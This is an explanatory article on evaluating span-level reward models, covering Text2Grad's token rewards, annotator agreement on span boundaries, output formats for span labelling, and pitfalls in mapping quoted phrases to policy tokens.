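# Measuring how well a reward model locates the good and poor spans of a text

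## How marked spans become a training reward

A reward model judges another model's outputs, and developers use its judgments as rewards when they train that other model. Most reward models for language models return one number per answer, but some also mark passages within the answer as good or poor. Each marked passage is a *span*, a continuous stretch of text with a start position and an end position. A span's *polarity* is its label, good or poor, and text outside every span counts as neutral. A training program can convert the marks into rewards for individual words, so that the model being trained becomes more likely to write the good passages and less likely to write the poor ones. Misplaced marks reward or punish the wrong words, so *localisation*, the skill of marking the right place, is worth measuring separately from the skill of judging a whole answer correctly.

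### One score for a whole answer

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, then picks one token and appends it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. The language model being trained is called the *policy* because it determines the action taken in each state.

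In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. Developers train a reward model on those choices to score answers, then train the policy to write answers that score higher. The usual algorithm for this last stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO has the current policy write a batch of answers, then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to less. It also limits how far each batch can move the policy from the version that wrote the answers.

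The reward model's number has to go somewhere in the answer, and by convention it goes at the very end. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the reward on token $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what is lost when a whole answer gets a single score. The question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. One of the answer's two sentences wrongly claims that water takes longer to boil there, and the other correctly explains that it boils at a lower temperature. A conventional reward model gives the whole answer −0.35. PPO carries that number back from the last token to the earlier ones, but the number doesn't distinguish the true sentence from the false one. With many answers, training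 can still teach the model to favor true sentences, since they should turn up more often in the high-scoring answers.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* makes the same complaint, that a pass/fail reward or a preference label supplies a single bit of information per answer. A written comment supplies more than that, and is easier to obtain than a full demonstration of the right answer.

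### Rewards on parts of an answer

Wu and colleagues made an early case for rewarding parts of a text. They asked annotators to mark errors in answers to factual questions and sort them into three categories: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each category. The relevance model scores every sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons), the factuality model scores every sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. They assign each score to the last token of its segment.

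In the boiling-water example, the false sentence now gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The true sentence gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the answer as a whole gets +0.3 for completeness. If all the reward models carry equal weight, PPO receives separate rewards of −0.2 for the false sentence and +0.8 for the true one, before the completeness score is added.

A sentence splitter divides the answer beforehand, so these reward models only have to judge each piece, not find its boundaries. This is convenient but coarse, because one wrong date in a thirty-word sentence lowers the score of the whole sentence. A reward model that chooses its own spans can mark just the date, but it can also detect a real error and mark the wrong place.

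### The Text2Grad pipeline

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, contains the main published example of a reward model that chooses its own spans. The method turns written criticism into rewards on tokens. Wang and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts (the SLF5K dataset), Python programs (KodCode) and answers to open-ended questions (UltraFeedback).

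**Annotation.** The first labels come from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. To label a summary, GPT-4o receives the original post, the summary and a list of questions. It first works through the questions, which cover what the key points are, which of them the summary captures, and what is missing or inaccurate. It then writes a one-paragraph critique and lists up to two good phrases and up to two poor ones, though either list may be empty. The critique must support every phrase listed. For programs, the prompt also includes test results and any error output, which give GPT-4o some objective evidence.

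The limit of two phrases affects any later scoring of a reward model against these labels. The neutral text in a summary includes phrases that are neither good nor poor, as well as the third-best and third-worst phrases, which GPT-4o could not list. If a reward model marks the third-worst phrase as poor, it has arguably found a real fault, but the comparison will count it as a mistake.

**Training the reward model.** Wang and colleagues then train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to produce the same critique and the same lists when it sees the prompt and the answer. The reward model is thus itself a text generator, and its output is a paragraph followed by quoted phrases. If $c$ is the critique and $\mathcal{A}(y)$ the list of labelled spans, the model learns to write the sequence $z = [c; \mathcal{A}(y)]$ one token at a time, with the ordinary loss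 for language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\phi(z \mid x, y)\right].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and the loss is small when the model gives GPT-4o's text a high probability. The loss has no term for how much a predicted span overlaps with GPT-4o's span, so the reward model learns where spans begin and end only by learning to copy the right words.

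A program converts each quoted phrase into token positions. It searches the answer for the exact string, records the characters where the string starts and ends, and finds which of the policy's tokens cover that range. Character positions are necessary because GPT-4o and the Llama models split text into tokens differently.

**Assigning rewards.** Each token $t$ now gets a *token reward* $\delta_t$, according to the span $s_k$ in which it lies:

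$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } t \in s_k \text{ and } s_k \text{ is good} \\ -1 & \text{if } t \in s_k \text{ and } s_k \text{ is poor} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All tokens in a span get the same value, however long the span is. The formula doesn't define the value of a token that lies in both a good and a poor span. The paper's pseudocode processes the spans in order and overwrites earlier values, so such a token gets the value of the last span on the list that contains it.

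**Training the policy.** For every new answer that the policy writes, the reward model generates a fresh critique and fresh lists, and the program converts them into token rewards. GPT-4o plays no part at this stage. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model goes on top, and PPO does the rest. Wang and colleagues express the idea as a gradient, that is, a direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$:

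$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the preceding tokens. A reward of +1 pushes that probability up and −1 pushes it down, while a token with 0 drops out of the sum. (The PPO update that Wang and colleagues actually run replaces $\delta_t$ with an advantage, which also takes in the rewards on later tokens.)

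### The rule at work on one summary

The paper illustrates the labels with a summary of a post by a first-time novelist. GPT-4o's critique notes that the summary omits the writer's worry about rejection, and lists one good phrase and two poor ones. If we simplify by treating each word as one token, the token rewards are as follows.

| Text in the summary | Polarity | Tokens | Reward on each token |
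|---|---|---|---|
| "200 page unpublished novel" | good | 4 | +1 |
| "first time author" | poor | 3 | −1 |
| "finding a good editor" | poor | 4 | −1 |
| everything else | neutral | the rest | 0 |

The rewards add up to −3. A conventional reward model might well have given this summary a similar, mildly negative score, but it would not have identified the four words worth keeping.

Neither of the poor phrases is obviously false. The critique is about missing content, which has no position in the text. GPT-4o probably followed its instructions, which define a poor span to include a phrase that is "replaceable with more critical content", and so marked words that took up space the missing content could have filled. Another careful annotator could have picked different words, or none. Similarly, in the paper's programming example, the program lacks two checks that the task needs, and the reward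 model marks an existing loop instead. Wu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by letting annotators report missing information only about an answer as a whole. If a method requires a span for every fault, some of the reference spans will be somewhat arbitrary, and no reward model can be expected to match them exactly.

### Noticing, polarity and boundaries

To assign the right reward to the right tokens, a reward model has to detect that a passage should be marked, choose the right polarity for the mark, and find where the passage starts and ends. Each of these abilities can fail separately. Suppose GPT-4o's three phrases are the standard, and the reward model under test makes one kind of error at a time.

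If the reward model fails to detect anything wrong and leaves the poor list empty, the seven tokens that should have had −1 get 0. The policy learns nothing from them, but it isn't misled either.

It might instead list "200 page unpublished novel" as poor. The span's boundaries would be exactly right but its label would be wrong, so four tokens would get −1 instead of +1, and training would discourage the best phrase in the summary.

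Or the reward model might list "good editor" where GPT-4o had "finding a good editor". It marks the fault and labels it correctly, but its span starts two words late, so the two tokens in "good editor" get the right reward and the two in "finding a" get 0.

A test that requires an exact match of spans and labels counts all of these as the same kind of failure. Checking only whether the reward model found some fault in the summary would accept the span that starts late, but also the reversed label, which does the most damage.

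People also find it harder to mark exactly where an error starts and ends than to notice it. When Wu and colleagues had two annotators mark the same 300 examples, the annotators seldom agreed on an error's exact boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence or sub-sentence contained one. The project's reward models therefore score whole sentences and sub-sentences. The finding also suggests that part of any inaccuracy in Text2Grad's span boundaries comes from the difficulty of the task and would remain with a better model.

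Two reasonable tests of the Text2Grad reward model gave very different published results. Wang and colleagues had three people review 100 of its outputs per dataset and judge, as correct or incorrect, whether it had picked suitable spans and justified them in its critique. On UltraFeedback, the reviewers agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the same dataset, its boundary scores, measured against reference spans, were 0.40 for good spans and 0.27 for poor ones. These results are compatible because a reviewer will probably accept a sensible phrase with a sensible reason, even if another annotator would have begun the span three words earlier. A reviewer looking at the spans the model picked may also not notice the ones it left out. The 82% is therefore mostly evidence about noticing and polarity, not boundaries.

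### The steps of a measurement

Measuring localisation directly takes four steps.

1. Obtain *reference spans*, the spans that a human or model annotator has marked in a set of answers. The choice of annotator fixes what the result can mean. The Text2Grad reward model learned from GPT-4o, and a comparison with GPT-4o's spans measures how well it imitates GPT-4o.
2. Obtain *predicted spans* from the reward model under test, for the same answers, and express them as positions. A list of quotes is not enough, because the same phrase can occur twice in one answer, and a slightly altered quote may not occur at all.
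3. Score the predicted spans against the reference spans, with attention to polarity. Several formulas exist, and they treat a span that is nearly right very differently.
4. Interpret the score. A boundary score of 0.40 could be poor on answers where two annotators would mark almost the same words, and respectable on answers where they would not.

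## Collecting reference spans and checking how far annotators agree

Two careful annotators rarely mark the same spans in the same answer. They differ partly in taste and attention, and partly because the annotation guide, their written instructions, leaves some questions open. A reward model's score therefore depends on whose marks the evaluator uses as the reference. A good guide reduces this variation, and the evaluator has to measure what remains.

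### What the guide has to settle

The annotation guide has to define how wide a span should be. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "We put down the fire". Only "down" needs to change, but the paper's guide has annotators highlight "put down", because a teacher would explain the two words together. If a model marks only "down", its token precision (the share of predicted tokens that the reference also marks) is 1, but its token recall (the share of reference tokens that the prediction also marks) is 1/2, and it fails an exact match. If the guide required the smallest possible span, the same prediction would match the reference exactly.

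Without a firm rule for span boundaries, annotators follow their own habits. In *MockConf* (2025), a dataset of student interpreting, one annotator's spans were nearly twice as long as those of the others. The annotators could also differ over whether a paraphrase was one span or several. If a reference has one twelve-token span and a model splits the same words into three spans, the two cover the same tokens but have no exactly matching spans.

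The guide must also specify how many spans to mark. If annotators may mark only the two worst faults, a model that correctly finds a third loses precision. A model that reports only serious faults loses recall if annotators must mark every fault. Marking every fault also means marking minor ones, on which people agree less. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared people's marks on translation errors and found an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones.

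Some annotation guides let spans overlap. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, encouraged annotators to mark a passage as both liked and disliked if, for example, the content was good and the style was bad. This is a sensible way to record an opinion, but most scoring programs keep only one label per token. If the program keeps "good" for four tokens that carry both marks, it counts four errors against a model that labelled them poor, even though the annotator also marked them as disliked.

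Finally, unmarked text can mean that the annotator judged it neutral or that the annotator never considered it. Wang and colleagues give every unmarked token the value 0 when they score the Text2Grad reward model, so a prediction on unmarked text always counts against it. That is fair only if the annotator would have marked anything worth marking. Where nobody knows, recall is the safer number, since it concerns only text that the annotator did mark. (Recall can't stand alone, though, because a model that marks the entire answer gets a recall of 1.)

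### Four annotators, 277 answers

The study by CH-Wang and colleagues is a good test of how people mark long answers under fairly loose instructions. They took documents from four sources (Yelp reviews, news, Wikipedia and AI research papers) and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote two answers to each question. In a pilot, three annotators marked 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers used those explanations to build a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one.

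Four new annotators then read the answers in pairs, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked their reasons, and chose the better answer. The dataset has 277 answers with 145 liked and 1,303 disliked spans, or about 0.5 and 4.7 per answer. The number of disliked spans per answer varied little by document source, from 4.5 for research papers to 5.0 for Wikipedia. Marking the spans added little work, as a pair took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 for choosing the better answer alone.

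The guide did not specify how many spans to highlight. To decide how wide a span should be, it told annotators to imagine directing another person's attention to what they liked or disliked, and to highlight the parts that would let that person "check this as quickly as possible". Two people can follow this instruction faithfully and highlight spans of different widths. One might highlight only a wrong date, and the other the whole sentence, because the date is hard to check without it.

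The spans also seem to have been very long. The paper reports about 115,000 highlighted words, or nearly 80 per span, whereas Text2Grad's spans on summaries average 7 to 9 tokens. A boundary three words off barely lowers token recall on an 80-word span but cuts it by almost half on a seven-word span. Both errors count as failures under exact match, and annotators can reasonably start and end a paragraph-long span in many places.

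All the annotators marked the same 100 items, so CH-Wang and colleagues could measure agreement. On which answer was better, Fleiss's kappa was 0.47. Kappa compares the agreement that annotators reached with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}.$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all items. Four annotators form six pairs, so if three prefer answer A and one prefers B, three of the six pairs agree and the item contributes 0.5. The term $\bar{P}_e$ is the share of pairs that would agree if annotators chose at random, picking each option as often as it was picked in the real data. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the annotators chose A and B equally often and never declared a tie, $\bar{P}_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.47 means that pairs agreed about 74% of the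 time.

On exact spans and the reasons for them, CH-Wang and colleagues describe the agreement simply as "negligible".

Kappa doesn't transfer well from choices to spans. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that coefficients of this kind need a fixed set of units to label, whereas annotators who are free to mark any span decide how many units there are and where they lie. Researchers can get round this by treating each token as a unit. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) did this for errors that three people marked in generated text, using Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.37 for tokens, but 0.90 for the total number of errors per system. Adding up errors over many texts averages out individual habits, so annotators can agree closely on which system is worse even when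 they disagree about which words are wrong.

### Omissions, shifted boundaries and real disagreement

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that their annotators weren't actively disagreeing when they marked different passages. The annotators were not asked to label every good and bad passage, so each could leave out many marks that they would "nonetheless endorse as reasonable if asked". The researchers add in a footnote that annotators may also have given much the same feedback on spans with slightly different boundaries.

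Omissions and shifted boundaries both lower exact agreement, but the endorsement argument explains only omissions. If Ann marks a sentence that Ben left unmarked, he may well accept her mark when he sees it, since leaving it unmarked wasn't a judgement. If Ann marks the whole sentence and Ben marks only its last clause, he has already chosen how far the fault extends. He might accept Ann's span too, but then the fault has several acceptable boundaries, and an exact match with either person's span is a poor standard. Ben might also reject Ann's mark, or have already marked the sentence as liked.

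Any mixture of these could produce negligible exact agreement. One could separate them by counting how many of Ann's spans overlap none of Ben's, how many overlap one of the same polarity, and how many overlap one of the opposite polarity, and then showing Ben the spans he left out.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) did show machine translation annotators each other's marks. Professional translators reviewed existing error spans without knowing who had made them. They could keep, change or delete each span and add new ones. The researchers also planted false error marks on one or two tokens that none of the original three annotators had marked. The ranges below cover two language pairs, and the last column gives new marks as a percentage of those shown.

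| Marks shown to the translator | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator's | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system's | about 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |
| Planted false errors | 13–25% | 4–5% | 71–82% | – |

These results support the argument from omission fairly well. Translators left almost two thirds of a colleague's marks unchanged and added many errors that the colleague had missed. They also found plenty of new errors when they reviewed their own earlier annotations, which is a good reason not to treat unmarked text as neutral.

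But they also deleted 21–25% of a colleague's marks. Since they deleted 10–11% of their own on a second look, roughly 11 to 14 percentage points reflect disagreement between people. The true figure may be higher, because some translators deferred to what they were shown, including one who kept 79% of the planted errors. I expect people to disagree even more about what they like in an open-ended answer than about errors in a translation.

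When the same translators worked independently, the character-level F1 between their annotations was only 0.31 to 0.35. People can therefore accept most of each other's marks even when the marks they make alone overlap poorly, much as CH-Wang and colleagues suppose. When both sets of annotations had been reviewed, F1 rose only to between 0.36 and 0.39.

The best evidence on how far annotators agree about span boundaries comes from Coyne and colleagues. Two annotators highlighted the text that a comment should refer to, using examples from a corpus of learner errors with corrections, so they had little chance of overlooking an error. In the first batch of 114 examples, their highlights matched exactly 18% of the time, with a token F1 of 0.375. After the researchers rewrote the guide's section on highlighting, exact matches rose to 52% in the next batch and 54% in the last, while token F1 rose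 to 0.70 and then 0.78.

So a better guide can remove much of the boundary disagreement, though nearly half of the highlights still differed somewhere. Both annotators were authors of the paper and discussed their disagreements between batches, so hired annotators might agree less. In *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false passages in fake news, exact agreement was also much lower than agreement under a relaxed match, even though the guide had rules for details such as prepositions at the edge of a span.

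CH-Wang and colleagues treat variation among their annotators as information about the breadth of human preferences. This suits their purpose, which was to have a model rewrite the disliked passages and then train on the rewrites. On that view, though, one person's marks are a sample from a larger set of acceptable marks, which makes the spans harder to use as a reference for scoring a reward model.

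### References written by GPT-4o

The Text2Grad references have the same problem in a more controlled form, because the prompts instruct GPT-4o to be selective. The prompt for summaries limits it to two positive and two negative phrases and specifies "only the most impactful phrases". The UltraFeedback prompt sets no number but specifies the "most essential and impactful phrases".

Suppose a summary has three equally poor phrases of four tokens each. GPT-4o, which supplies the reference, lists two of them, and the reward model lists all three. The reward model's recall is 1, but its precision is only 8/12, or 0.67, even though all the phrases it listed are poor. A reference that omits valid spans is *incomplete*, and it understates the precision of any model that finds them.

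A reward model trained on GPT-4o's lists will probably also learn to stop at two phrases, so the limit lowers its score when it and GPT-4o choose different phrases. If a text has four equally poor phrases and each model picks two at random, they will have one in common on average. The reward model's expected precision and recall are then both 0.5, even though it never marks a wrong phrase. A low score on capped references can therefore come from poor judgement or from a text with more faults than the cap allows.

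An evaluator can check for this by showing people the unmatched predictions and asking whether each one is valid. Kasner and colleagues did something similar with model-written marks on generated reports and on propaganda. They judged about half of a sample of 216 marks to be correct, without knowing where each mark came from. Yet the marks they judged correct had only a 24% character overlap with the human reference when the error category also had to match, and 51% when it didn't.

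They judged a sample of the human marks on the generated reports in the same way and found only 45% correct. The annotators were crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. So references can be wrong as well as incomplete, and a model can lose points for not repeating an annotator's mistake.

A model that marks reference spans may choose different ones from people, and its threshold for marking can be lower or higher than theirs. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same guide as human annotators and asked it to extract passages of low-quality AI writing. GPT-5 marked 374 spans where people had marked 135, and the overlap was low. In contrast, human annotators found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems that Riley and colleagues tested.

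GPT-4o and human annotators can also differ in their balance of good and poor marks. In the UltraFeedback evaluation, GPT-4o's references contain 1,150 good spans and 812 poor ones, while the annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study marked nine disliked spans for every liked one. The comparison is loose because the answers and instructions were different, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4o's marks can replace human ones.

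Human reviewers agreed with the Text2Grad reward model 82% of the time on UltraFeedback and 94% of the time on programs. This doesn't settle the question, because the reviewers saw spans that were already marked. Like some of the translators in the re-annotation study, they may have deferred to those marks.

### Measuring the human ceiling

A model that reaches a token F1 of 0.40 is close to human performance if annotators working from the same guide reach 0.45 with each other, but far behind if they reach 0.80. The annotators' score is often called the *human ceiling*, and an evaluator can obtain it as follows.

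1. Have at least three people mark the same answers independently, using the guide that will produce the reference spans.
2. Treat one person's spans as if a model had predicted them, and score them against each of the other people's spans. Use the same metric as for the model, with the same rules for polarity and for converting text to tokens.
3. Repeat this with each person in turn, and average the results.
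4. Score the model against the same individuals in the same way.
5. Resample the answers many times and recompute both averages, to see whether the gap between them could be chance.

The model and the held-out person need comparable references. Scoring the model against four people's combined marks and each person against three people's would be unfair, since the larger set will usually contain more spans to match. The evaluator also needs a rule for answers where neither side marks anything, because F1 is then undefined. Kasner and colleagues handle empty annotations with a separate score, which is 1 if neither annotator marks anything and $1/(1+n)$ if one marks nothing and the other marks $n$ spans.

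Almaghout and colleagues applied the same F1 measures to pairs of people and to pairs of a person and a model, using translations from a 2023 competition. When two spans counted as matching if they shared at least one character, F1 was 0.51 between people and 0.39 to 0.44 between people and four language models. When F1 was based on the characters in common, it was 0.43 between people and 0.27 to 0.39 between people and the models. The highest model score of 0.39 looks low on a scale from 0 to 1 but is close to the human score of 0.43.

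The ceiling also depends on the kind of fault. People reached 0.37 on mistranslations but only 0.19 on awkward wording. Awkward wording is probably closer to readers' complaints about open-ended answers. A model can still be far below the ceiling. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 competition in which the best automatic systems had a character-level F1 of 9–13%, compared with 47% for human annotators.

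Calling the agreement between annotators a "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model can exceed it. Suppose three annotators each mark the same central fault and one fault that the others don't, with all spans equally long. Any two of them share half of their marks, for an F1 of 0.5. A model that marks only the central fault has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 against each annotator, for an F1 of 0.67. It scores higher than the annotators do against each other, even though it misses every fault that only one of them marked.

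A ceiling set by human agreement can't support much of a conclusion either if it is very low. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement on which passages had no errors, and found 0.15 between one model and the annotators but only 0.10 among the annotators themselves. Both figures are too low to give much reason to trust the labels.

To interpret Text2Grad's boundary scores of 0.40 and 0.27, an evaluator would need two comparison figures. The first is how well GPT-4o agrees with itself when it annotates the same answers a second time, independently. That agreement is the relevant limit for a reward model trained to imitate GPT-4o. The second is how well people agree with each other and with GPT-4o when several of them mark the answers using the same prompt.

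## Getting spans out of a generative model and finding them in the text

A reward model can also score lower because of how it has to report its spans. Some language models, called encoders, label each token of their input, so every label comes with a position. A generative model, such as the Text2Grad reward model, can only write text, so it has to describe each span's position in words or numbers, and a program has to find that position in the answer. If the description is ambiguous or slightly wrong, the program marks the wrong tokens or none at all, even when the model has detected a real fault.

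### Three ways to refer to a passage

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sort the existing output formats into three families: tagging, indexing and matching. A short answer about house plants shows how they differ:

> Water the fern twice a week. Water the cactus twice a week.

Suppose a text recommends "twice a week" first for a fern and then for a cactus. The advice is good for the fern but bad for the cactus, so a model has to mark the second "twice a week" as poor.

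In *tagging*, the model copies the whole answer and puts a tag before and after the passage. The tags give the passage's position if the copy is exact, but language models often correct typos, capitalization and even factual errors as they copy, and then the copy no longer lines up with the original. Tagging also takes a lot of output, since the model here writes twelve words to mark three.

In *indexing*, the model gives the start and end positions as numbers. The passage runs from character 46 up to but not including character 58, counting from 0. The output is short, but a language model receives its input as tokens, so it has no direct access to character positions, and it counts badly. Some researchers insert position numbers into the text beforehand, which makes the text less natural and perhaps harder to judge.

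In *matching*, which Text2Grad uses, the model quotes the passage and a program searches the text for the quote. The model still has to copy accurately, but only a few words. A quote that occurs more than once is ambiguous unless the model adds an occurrence number ("the second 'twice a week'"), which again requires it to count.

Quoting takes few tokens, which matters when a reward model has to mark every new answer that the policy writes. Wang and colleagues report that their span annotations on UltraFeedback took 40 tokens per answer, compared with 273 for labelling every token. In *Semantic Span Annotation*, Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) chose tagging even though it takes more tokens, because quotes fail when the same string plays different roles in a document.

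### How much the format changes the result

Semin and colleagues tested the formats on four tasks:

- finding names of people, organisations and places in 7,523 texts in 13 languages
- finding grammatical errors in 504 texts by learners of English
- finding minor and major errors in 867 translations
- finding phrases that fit a pattern in 1,000 random sequences of about 100 English words, for example every word followed by "dry" unless "house" comes before it.

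The experiments used three open models, with 8, 24 and 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives results for the smallest open model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. The scores are F1 in percent, with partial credit for partly overlapping spans and none for a span in the wrong category. In the row for plain quotes, the software also forced the model to write its list in valid syntax.

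| Output format | Names | Grammar | Translation | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged copy | 63.4 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 52.9 |
| Character positions | 17.8 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Character positions, with numbers inserted in the text | 39.6 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 49.1 |
| Quotes | 71.0 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 30.4 |
| Quotes with occurrence numbers | 71.1 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 73.4 |

With the same model and texts, the choice of format changes the score on names and patterns by more than 50 points. An evaluator who tried only character positions might have concluded that Qwen3-8B can't recognise a name. Occurrence numbers more than double the score on patterns, where phrases often repeat by design, but make little difference elsewhere.

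On translation errors, the score is low in every format. Qwen3-8B never scored above 27, even when Semin and colleagues ignored the category and so didn't penalise it for calling a minor error major. Of the four tasks, this is probably the closest to criticising an open-ended answer. The result suggests that a better format would recover only a few points there, and that most of the shortfall comes from the model's judgement or from disagreement over the reference spans.

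The format also affects how wide the spans are. On the grammar task, the reference spans covered an average of 59 characters per text, while tagging models marked 42 and quoting models marked 198. Semin and colleagues suggest that a tag fits naturally around the exact error, while a quote tends to cover a whole segment of the sentence. This may be why tagging did best on grammar. In Text2Grad, both GPT-4o and the reward model produce quotes, so they would share any tendency towards wide spans. That tendency would lower the reward model's score more if its spans were compared with those that people highlight with a mouse.

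Quotes can't mark missing text either, so when a learner had left out a word, Semin and colleagues had the quoting models give a neighbouring word. Text2Grad has the same problem when a critique is about missing content.

A model's score depends on its instructions as well as on the output format and the model's general ability. Goyal and colleagues used tagging throughout and varied the instructions. On financial reports with 139 types of figure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored an exact-match F1 of 8.8% when given only the names of the types, and 57.5% when also given their definitions. The format and model were the same both times, so the low first score came mostly from unclear labels.

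### Forcing the model to quote exactly

Semin and colleagues also devised a method, LogitMatch, that makes it impossible for a model to misquote. A language model's token probabilities come from raw scores called *logits*, and LogitMatch alters these to rule out some of the tokens while the model is writing a quote. It has three modes:

1. In *default* mode, the model writes freely.
2. When the model reaches the place for a quote, LogitMatch switches to *select* mode, and the model can only pick a token that occurs in the input. That token starts the quote.
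3. LogitMatch then switches to *copy* mode, where the model can only continue with the next token of the input or close the quotation marks. Closing them returns it to default mode.

In practice, the rule for copy mode has to be looser, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. The input may contain "Hello" as one token while the model starts with "Hel" and continues with "lo". LogitMatch therefore allows any token that correctly continues the text. It also has to recognise tokens that combine the closing quotation mark with a comma or a line break.

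Every quote then occurs in the input, but the scores hardly change. With occurrence numbers, Qwen3-8B went from 71.1 to 71.5 on names, from 16.6 to 16.9 on grammar, from 10.8 to 13.9 on translation and from 73.4 to 73.2 on patterns. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. In a master's thesis that covers seven models, *Span Labeling with Decoder-Only Large Language Models*, Semin (2026) also found a "negligible F1 change".

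LogitMatch helps more when the input looks unusual. The texts in the names dataset have spaces around punctuation, and Llama-3.3-70B changed "Saint - Gaudens" to "Saint-Gaudens", which an exact search couldn't find. LogitMatch also helped more when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, raising its score on patterns, with occurrence numbers, from 69.5 to 81.3.

LogitMatch needs access to the logits, so Semin and colleagues couldn't readily use it with GPT-5-mini. A developer could add it to the Text2Grad reward model, a fine-tuned open model, but presumably not to GPT-4o. Even with LogitMatch, the quote "twice a week" would only be guaranteed to occur in the answer, and a developer would still need to determine which of the two occurrences it refers to.

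### From a quote to the policy's tokens

After Text2Grad's program finds a quote's character interval, it splits the interval into tokens with the policy's tokenizer. In the example, the correct interval is 46 to 58, and the tokens for "twice", "a" and "week" in the second sentence should each get −1. This can go wrong in several ways.

**The phrase occurs twice.** The reward model lists "twice a week" as poor because, according to its critique, the cactus needs less water. An ordinary text search returns the first occurrence, at characters 15 to 27, which is the good advice about the fern. Those three tokens get −1, and the bad advice about the cactus gets 0. An evaluator comparing positions would find no overlap with the reference span, although the model's judgement was right. If the reward model also lists "twice a week" as good, for the fern, both quotes match the same three tokens and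 the later score overwrites the earlier one. Wang and colleagues give no rule for choosing between occurrences. The longer quote "cactus twice a week" would be unique, but it includes a word that isn't part of the error.

**One word is different.** The reward model quotes "Water the cacti twice a week". The exact search finds nothing, so every token gets 0. A *fuzzy* search, which accepts near matches, could find the passage, but it can also match the wrong sentence. If it counts differing words, the sentences about the fern and the cactus are equally close to the quote, since each differs by one word. If it then takes the first of the two, the good advice gets the penalty again.

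**A token straddles the boundary.** Many tokenizers store a word together with the space before it. The Hugging Face forum thread *Qwen tokenizer, omit Ġ from offset_mapping* describes this problem in matching words to tokens, where a token's recorded position included the space. In the example, the token for the second "twice" starts at character 45, but the quote starts at 46. A program that accepts only tokens wholly inside the interval would drop "twice" and the first word of most other spans.

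The usual remedy is to accept every token that overlaps the interval, as a function documented in docs.rs' *OffsetMapping* does, but this can include text outside the quote. In the line of code `for i in range(n):`, a tokenizer may store the last two characters as one token. A quote of `range(n)` then ends in the middle of that token, and the reward or penalty also applies to the colon. Wang and colleagues more cautiously assign 0 to the text affected when the tokenizers disagree about a boundary, so the policy may miss part of a signal but doesn't receive a wrong one.

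The program can also look up the wrong tokens. If it tokenizes "twice a week" separately from the answer, the first token has no space before it and may differ from the token in the answer. The policy may also have written a word as two tokens that the tokenizer would normally join. The safest method is to keep the tokens the policy produced, record the character interval of each, and select tokens by position.

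### Quotes that match nothing

Wang and colleagues checked how many quotes in their annotations didn't occur word for word in the answer. The share was 0.93% for programs, 1.30% for summaries and 2.47% for open-ended questions. Open-ended questions had the highest share even though their prompt requires exact quotes. Their answers are long, averaging about 276 tokens, which may give GPT-4o more opportunity to misquote.

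These rates are for GPT-4o's annotations, which Wang and colleagues filtered before training the reward model. Wang and colleagues don't give a rate for the reward model, which is smaller and might misquote more often. If 2.47% of the 1,460 spans it predicted on UltraFeedback were also missing from the answers, that would be about 36 spans, far too few to account for boundary scores of 0.40 and 0.27.

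Wang and colleagues reasonably present the low rates as evidence that the reward signals rest on text the model wrote. But a verbatim quote can still mark the wrong place. If the search puts the complaint about the cactus on the fern, the quote still counts as matched.

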